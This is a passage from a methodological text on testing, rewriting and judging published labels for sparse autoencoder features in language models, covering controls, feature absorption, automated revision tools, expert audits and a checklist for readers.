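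The researchers conclude that each feature is replaceable but that the three are jointly necessary. That is a strong conclusion, since suppressing all three caused a failure in only a tenth of the texts. Suppressing only the philosophy feature, with an edit about as large as the joint one, produced the codes in 1 of 90 texts, so the size of the edit explains little of the difference. Nobody reading the three labels would expect suppressing these features to damage a recipe.

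The model may also be able to reach the same answer another way. In the key story, the edit changes the feature at a full stop, but the model can still use the earlier sentences about the pockets when it processes the question. If it works out the lie only when the question requires it, as Prakash and colleagues' findings suggest it might, changing the feature at the full stop will have no effect. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct may also carry the property, and these edits don't change that part.

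An edit may fail because it is in the wrong place or too weak. On Pythia 160M, Delisle and Tan edited only the last token and changed no verbs. In a second experiment, they edited every token and succeeded on 15.6% of prompts with the corrected ranking. That experiment also differed in other ways, such as editing the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, so the choice of tokens may not explain the whole difference.

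A null result is more informative with a positive control, in which the researcher replaces the entire activation vector with the donor's at the same layer and tokens. For one task, Zhang and colleagues required this replacement and the edit to their selected features to each change the answer on at least half of the inputs. If the full replacement doesn't change the answer, a null result for a single feature means little. If the full replacement changes the answer on 90% of inputs and editing the feature changes it on none, the feature's value is not enough to determine the answer at that point in the model. The feature could still contribute alongside others, or matter in another task.

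### Features defined by what they promote

Some features are most accurately described by a word or kind of word that they make more likely. For example, a feature that promotes "are" might be active at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" but inactive at the same word in "The key to the cabinet". Its top-activating examples end in many different nouns, and a reader who looks for what those nouns have in common will probably choose a wrong label. A fair minimal pair for this feature keeps the current word the same and changes which word should come next.

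Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite two studies on such features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described features by their effect on the model's output, and found that descriptions based on inputs do not capture this effect. Arad and colleagues found that features rarely score highly both for responding to a concept and for producing it.

The quickest way to see what a feature promotes is to compare its decoder direction with the output vector u(w) that the model uses to score each token w. If the feature's contribution reached the end of the model unchanged, it would alter the score by

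change in score of w ≈ f · (d · u(w))

Later layers also process the contribution, so the resulting list of words can be misleading. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* gives two examples. One feature's list contained "comedy" and "comedian", but steering with it produced embarrassment in two of three texts. Another feature's list contained vague words such as "atmospheric" and "impact", but all three texts steered with it expressed awe.

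A direct test measures the feature's effect on the model's output. Suppose the label is "promotes reflexive pronouns". The researcher collects new texts on which the feature is active, ablates the feature, and records the change in score for "himself", "herself" and "themselves". The matched controls are words instead of texts. "Him", "her" and "them" refer to the same people without being reflexive, and a few unrelated words of similar frequency show whether the ablation lowers scores in general. If the score for "him" falls as much as the score for "himself", the feature promotes pronouns for people, and the word "reflexive" in the label is wrong.

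## Rewriting a label after the test, and judging a published one

A feature that fails part of a test usually still responds to something, and the results often show what. The researcher can then rewrite the label to describe only what the results support.

### Matching the wording to the results

Neuronpedia labels one feature in a large SAE for Gemma 3 27B "lasting, enduring, eternal states". Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, found that the most active token in the feature's top-activating examples was always "forever". It was always "sometimes" for a feature labelled "introduces contingencies", and always "nasty" for one labelled "describing bad or unpleasant things". Each label names a category, but the examples contain only one member of it.

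This makes "the word 'forever'" a likely label but does not prove it, because the feature might also be active, less strongly, on "eternal" or "permanent". A further test compares sentences that describe a lasting state without the word, such as "The statue will stand until the end of time", with sentences that use the word for something that ended, such as "The kettle took forever to boil". If the feature is active only on the second kind, the label should name the word.

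Other results call for different wordings. Two of the examples below come from *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which describes one feature that responds to days of the week mainly within full sentences, and another that responds both to clothing and to "Ernest". The rates for "furious" and the label about place names are invented.

| Result | What the label should do | Example |
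|---|---|---|
| Active on the word without the concept, silent on the concept without the word | Name the word | "the word 'forever'" |
| Active on the concept in some settings only | State the setting | "days of the week in full sentences" |
| Active on two unrelated things | Give both | "clothing, or the name Ernest" |
| Active on the word alone and on the concept alone | Give both, with rates | "the word 'furious' (95% of texts) and anger without it (40%)" |
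| Active as labelled, but editing it does not change the output | Claim detection only | "active on place names; no effect found on naming capitals" |

The last row needs the name of the task because a feature that plays no part in naming capitals might still matter in other tasks. The study of "reasoning" features by George Ma and colleagues included a small steering experiment that barely changed benchmark results, so the evidence would not have supported a label about how the model reasons, even for a feature that had passed their tests on texts.

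Meng and colleagues also built a tool that proposes labels without using any examples. It adds a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations near the end of a prompt for the "target concept". They fine-tuned the model's later layers to complete this prompt with a label. For the first feature above, the tool produced "forever". It can easily generate rival labels, but a label based on the decoder direction may not describe when the feature is active. The training labels also came from Neuronpedia, so the tool may reproduce some of their errors.

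On 1,000 features with especially well-supported Neuronpedia labels, the tool's best version agreed with the existing label 56.1% of the time. The judge was told to count two labels as agreeing if one was a subset of the other. By that rule, "forever" agrees with "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although the two predict different activations.

### When another feature takes over part of the concept

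A miss does not always show that the idea behind a label is wrong. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a feature for words that start with S that does not activate on "short" because a more specific feature activates instead. This is called feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's concept.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation vector at "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for starting with S and one for everything else about the word. With a separate feature for each direction, both activations are 1 and the penalty is 2λ, where λ is the penalty's strength. The SAE can instead learn a feature for "short" whose decoder direction lies halfway between the two. That feature reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. The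 general feature for starting with S then does not activate on "short", even though the vector still contains the information that the word starts with S.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, report what looks like a real case in Gemma 2 9B. Feature 13,143 is active on "station", "static" and "Stanford" but apparently not on "state", which activates feature 13,256. Each feature's label seemed right by itself, and an expert noticed the gap only when comparing the two features' examples side by side. An accurate label for the first feature would be "words starting with 'sta', except 'state'".

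*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes how researchers distinguish absorption from an ordinary miss. They train a linear probe for the concept on the model's full activations, then look for tokens on which the general feature fails but the probe is right. Such a token counts as absorbed if another feature is active on it, points in nearly the same direction as the probe and contributes to the probe's score. If three of ten cases of the concept are absorbed, the absorption score is 30%. If the probe also fails, the model may not represent the concept at that token, and absorption is a poor explanation for the miss.

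A group of features may therefore pass a test that its best member fails. But larger groups do better for other reasons as well. In their audit of neuron labels, Huang and colleagues also trained probes on groups of neurons and measured how well each group's activity matched a label. The scores are average F1 values:

| Neurons in the group | Chosen for similar labels | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
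| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Choosing 16 neurons by label gave an advantage of only 0.04. Someone who defends a label by pointing to a group of neurons should choose the group's members before the test and compare the group with random groups of the same size.

Absorption can also run the other way, with one general feature replacing several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this is cheaper. Suppose a text activates k related concepts, such as kinds of fruit, and each consists of a shared direction plus a part of its own with length α. An SAE that pays λ for every active feature can represent all k exactly at a cost of λk. It can also use only the shared direction, which costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The shared direction is cheaper if

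λ > α²k / (k − 1)

The comparison leaves out mixed solutions, which trained SAEs sometimes find. Still, it suggests that the penalty partly determines whether a dictionary contains "fruit", "apple" or both. The absence of a clean "fruit" feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks that concept.

### Revising a label and testing it again

Several methods automate the cycle of testing and rewriting. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, start from the complaint that automatic labels are too broad and ignore features with several meanings. They make three changes:

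- They test labels on close negatives, which are silent sentences chosen for their similarity to the feature's own texts.
- They write each label as a set of components, so that a feature with two triggers can have both in its label.
- They refine the label over several rounds, in a search that has the form of a tree.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi report that the component format and the tree search both improved the labels, and that the close negatives exposed biases in existing methods. Close negatives and components address different faults. Close negatives can show that the label "lasting, enduring, eternal states" is too broad, while components allow a label such as "clothing, or the name Ernest", where a single phrase would have to be broader to cover both.

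*SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that starts with several labels for each feature, writes texts to test them and revises them based on the activations. A later agent, in *From Input to Output* (2026), also scores labels on what the feature does to the model's output. Across 250 features it averaged 2.92 rounds of revision, and only eight features reached the limit of ten. The output score rose for 69.6% of features. The lower of the label's two input scores rose for 35.2%, stayed the same for 64.4% and fell for one feature. If the agent used these same scores to choose its final labels, selection alone could explain why so few fell.

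Each revision of a label therefore needs a new set of test items, just as a feature chosen from a dictionary does. Suppose a researcher tries ten wordings on 50 items, every wording is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The best of the ten will typically score about 89% on those items and fall back to 80% on new ones. The risk of overestimating accuracy is greater when the researcher adds an exception for each observed mistake, because such a label can fit the old items perfectly whether or not the exceptions are real.

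Zhang, Yuan and colleagues followed this rule with a measurement instead of a label. They used 50 families of words from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, to choose a way to measure the relation between general and specific features. They then applied the method to new families without changing it. The correlation their theory predicts weakened slightly, from −0.681 to −0.605 in one layer and from −0.933 to −0.914 in another. A much weaker correlation would have suggested that the method worked only for the first 50 families.

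### Bad labels and bad features

Rewriting a label cannot help if the feature has no consistent pattern. Meng and colleagues read the top-activating examples of 200 random features from another layer of Gemma 3 27B and found no coherent pattern for 155 of them. Of the other 45 features, 23 had an accurate label on Neuronpedia and 22 did not.

Kim and colleagues' tool, DECODE, helps experts separate the two problems. For each feature, it shows 20 activating examples from across the range of strengths, labels from three language models, and three automatic scores for each label. The expert first compares features with similar decoder directions and looks for arbitrary splits, like the one between "sta" and "state". The expert then judges whether the labels fit the examples and, if they don't, whether the labels missed a pattern or the feature has none. A classifier trained on these judgements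 then assesses the remaining features in the dictionary.

Three experts used DECODE on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each worked for about two hours and made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand.

| Diagnosis | Where the fault lies | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | no fault found | 45–51% |
| Missed a word pattern or a context | label | 5–9% |
| Noisy activation | feature | 43–46% |
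| Arbitrary split | pair of features | under 1% |

The fix depends on the diagnosis. A better prompt for the labelling model might fix the problem in the second row, but it would not fix the one in the third, which needs a better SAE.

The shares are rough because the classifier made nearly all the judgements, and made them poorly. Kim and colleagues checked 233 features against reference judgements that one of them had made with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They averaged F1 over the five diagnoses, counting missed word patterns and missed contexts separately. The experts' own judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but the classifier's extensions of them scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The broad finding that noisy features outnumber bad labels is more secure, since all three experts reached it. Automatic scores alone would have hidden this, because a rule based only on them recognised 10% of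 the noisy features and passed 58% of them as well explained. The experts recognised 67% to 87%.

"Well explained" is also weaker evidence for a label than it sounds, because the experts saw only texts that activate the feature, and the automatic scores used random texts that don't. A "forever" feature labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states" could easily pass. One expert asked for a way to type in new text and see whether the feature responds, which would allow the tests that DECODE lacks.

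The order in which people see the label and the examples also affects their judgement. For feature 10,361, one expert read the proposed label "missing" first, searched the examples for it, found few matches and rejected the label. On a closer look, the expert noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. This expert reversed two more judgements in the same way, while the two who read the examples first did not have this problem. Kim and colleagues recommend that tools show the examples before the labels.

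### Are words too vague?

Huang and colleagues doubt that a phrase can describe a feature precisely enough to be tested, as all of this assumes. One of the neuron labels they audited is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Another is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover toppings, all Italian food or both. More than 30% of the labels in that collection contain the phrase "related to". Readers can't ask the model that wrote a label to clarify it, as they could with a person. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better.

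Boggust and colleagues tried something close to this. In their notation, a "symbol" matches an exact string such as "color", a "lexeme" also matches "colors" and "coloring", and a "field" matches members of a category, such as "red" and "blue". Other parts of the notation restrict a label to a context or join alternatives. The writer has to choose between a symbol for "forever" and a field for lasting states, which ordinary labels often leave open.

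These labels scored about as well as ordinary ones on automatic tests and were much shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 139 for one common method. When the labelling model was given different samples of a feature's texts, it produced identical labels 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that use ordinary language. But the automatic tests compared activating texts with random ones, so they provide little evidence of whether the labels correctly separate activating texts from similar texts that don't activate the feature.

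A study with 24 AI experts tested this more directly. Given a label, each participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. For 9 of 12 features, the gap in activation between the phrases and the near miss was at least as large with the formal labels. One participant read "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format" as covering any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", while everyone who saw the formal version included it. Huang and colleagues describe the same problem with "specifically".

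The notation is less vague, but some vagueness remains because each field is still defined by a word. Boggust and colleagues mention a feature for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift that was labeled "musician", which wrongly implies that "guitarist" would activate it. Ordinary language can meet much of the objection if the label is published with its test. "Lying" is vague until the researcher picks a definition and publishes the stories, which show readers which statements count. The objection is stronger for features whose texts have nothing nameable in common. One such feature's formal label was a list of alternatives including "by", "last", "then" and an opening bracket, which do not form a concept in any choice of language.

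### Questions for a published label

A reader who comes across a label in a paper can check it with a few questions:

| Question | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Does the label make clear whether it means a word, a category or a situation? | A label that fits any result |
| Did anyone test the concept without its usual words? | A label that is too broad |
| Did anyone test the usual words without the concept? | A cue mistaken for the concept |
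| Does the label separate the feature from similar ones? | One label for many features |
| What did a control feature or dictionary score? | A test that almost anything passes |
| Did the final wording face new items? | A label fitted to its own test |
| If the claim is about behaviour, did an intervention bear it out? | Detection mistaken for use |

The fourth question comes from *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026). McCann found that an average label supplies only 70% of the information needed to identify its feature. Identifying one feature in a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14 bits. A label that supplies 9.8 bits leaves 4.2, which is equivalent to choosing among about 18 features. McCann proves that detection scores do not change when many features share a label.

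The fifth matters because partly random SAEs can score almost as well as trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained ones scored 0.90. The checklist by van der Ben and colleagues covers what else a paper should report about its scores.

Meng and colleagues' tool labelled feature 85,263 "lively atmosphere". Neuronpedia's label is "energetic social activities and atmospheres". The feature's most active token is always "lively", in texts about debates, music, places and atmospheres. The tool's label looks too narrow, since a lively debate is not an atmosphere, and it does not make clear whether the word itself matters. Meng and colleagues report no test of the concept without the word ("The square was packed with dancers") or of the word without the concept ("Nobody could call the funeral lively"). They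 also do not compare the feature with its neighbours.

Meng and colleagues do have a control for the tool as a whole. Before fine-tuning, the same model's answers matched the existing labels less than 3% of the time, so the tool has clearly learned something about features in general. But this does not test the wording of the label for feature 85,263, which they picked as an illustration. They also don't report intervening on the feature to see whether it makes the model write about lively places. For now, the evidence supports the label "the word 'lively'", and only for the feature's strongest activations.

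### Which labels deserve a full test

Human attention limits labelling more than money does. EleutherAI, a research group, put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $8,500, even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model. The experts who used DECODE took between half a minute and just over a minute for each judgement. At one minute per feature, a million features would take 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, and that covers only looking at the examples. Templates, matched controls and interventions take far longer.

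Researchers should use the full design when a decision or a paper's main claim depends on the label. For example, a company may use the feature to monitor a model for deception, or someone may plan to edit or steer it in a deployed system. There are usually few such labels. If a search for "deception" returns twenty candidates and the monitor will use three, only those three need the full design. A label that only helps someone browse a dictionary can stay approximate, provided nobody later cites it as a finding.

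For the rest, a first screen could run automatically. It would set aside features whose examples have no coherent pattern. For each remaining label, a language model would write ten texts that have the concept but none of the feature's top tokens, ten that have those tokens but not the concept, and ten that have neither. If the feature is active on none of the first ten, its true activation rate on such texts is probably below 26%, and the label is too broad. If it is active on all ten, the rate is probably above 74%. Both limits use 95% confidence and assume the texts are independent.

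Results in between are inconclusive with so few texts. Using a sequential test like Khera's, the researcher can add texts only for the features with those results and stop as soon as the answer is clear. Passing the screen would rule out the crudest mistakes, such as labeling a feature for the word "forever" as a feature for eternity, but a label that a monitor relies on would still need the full test.
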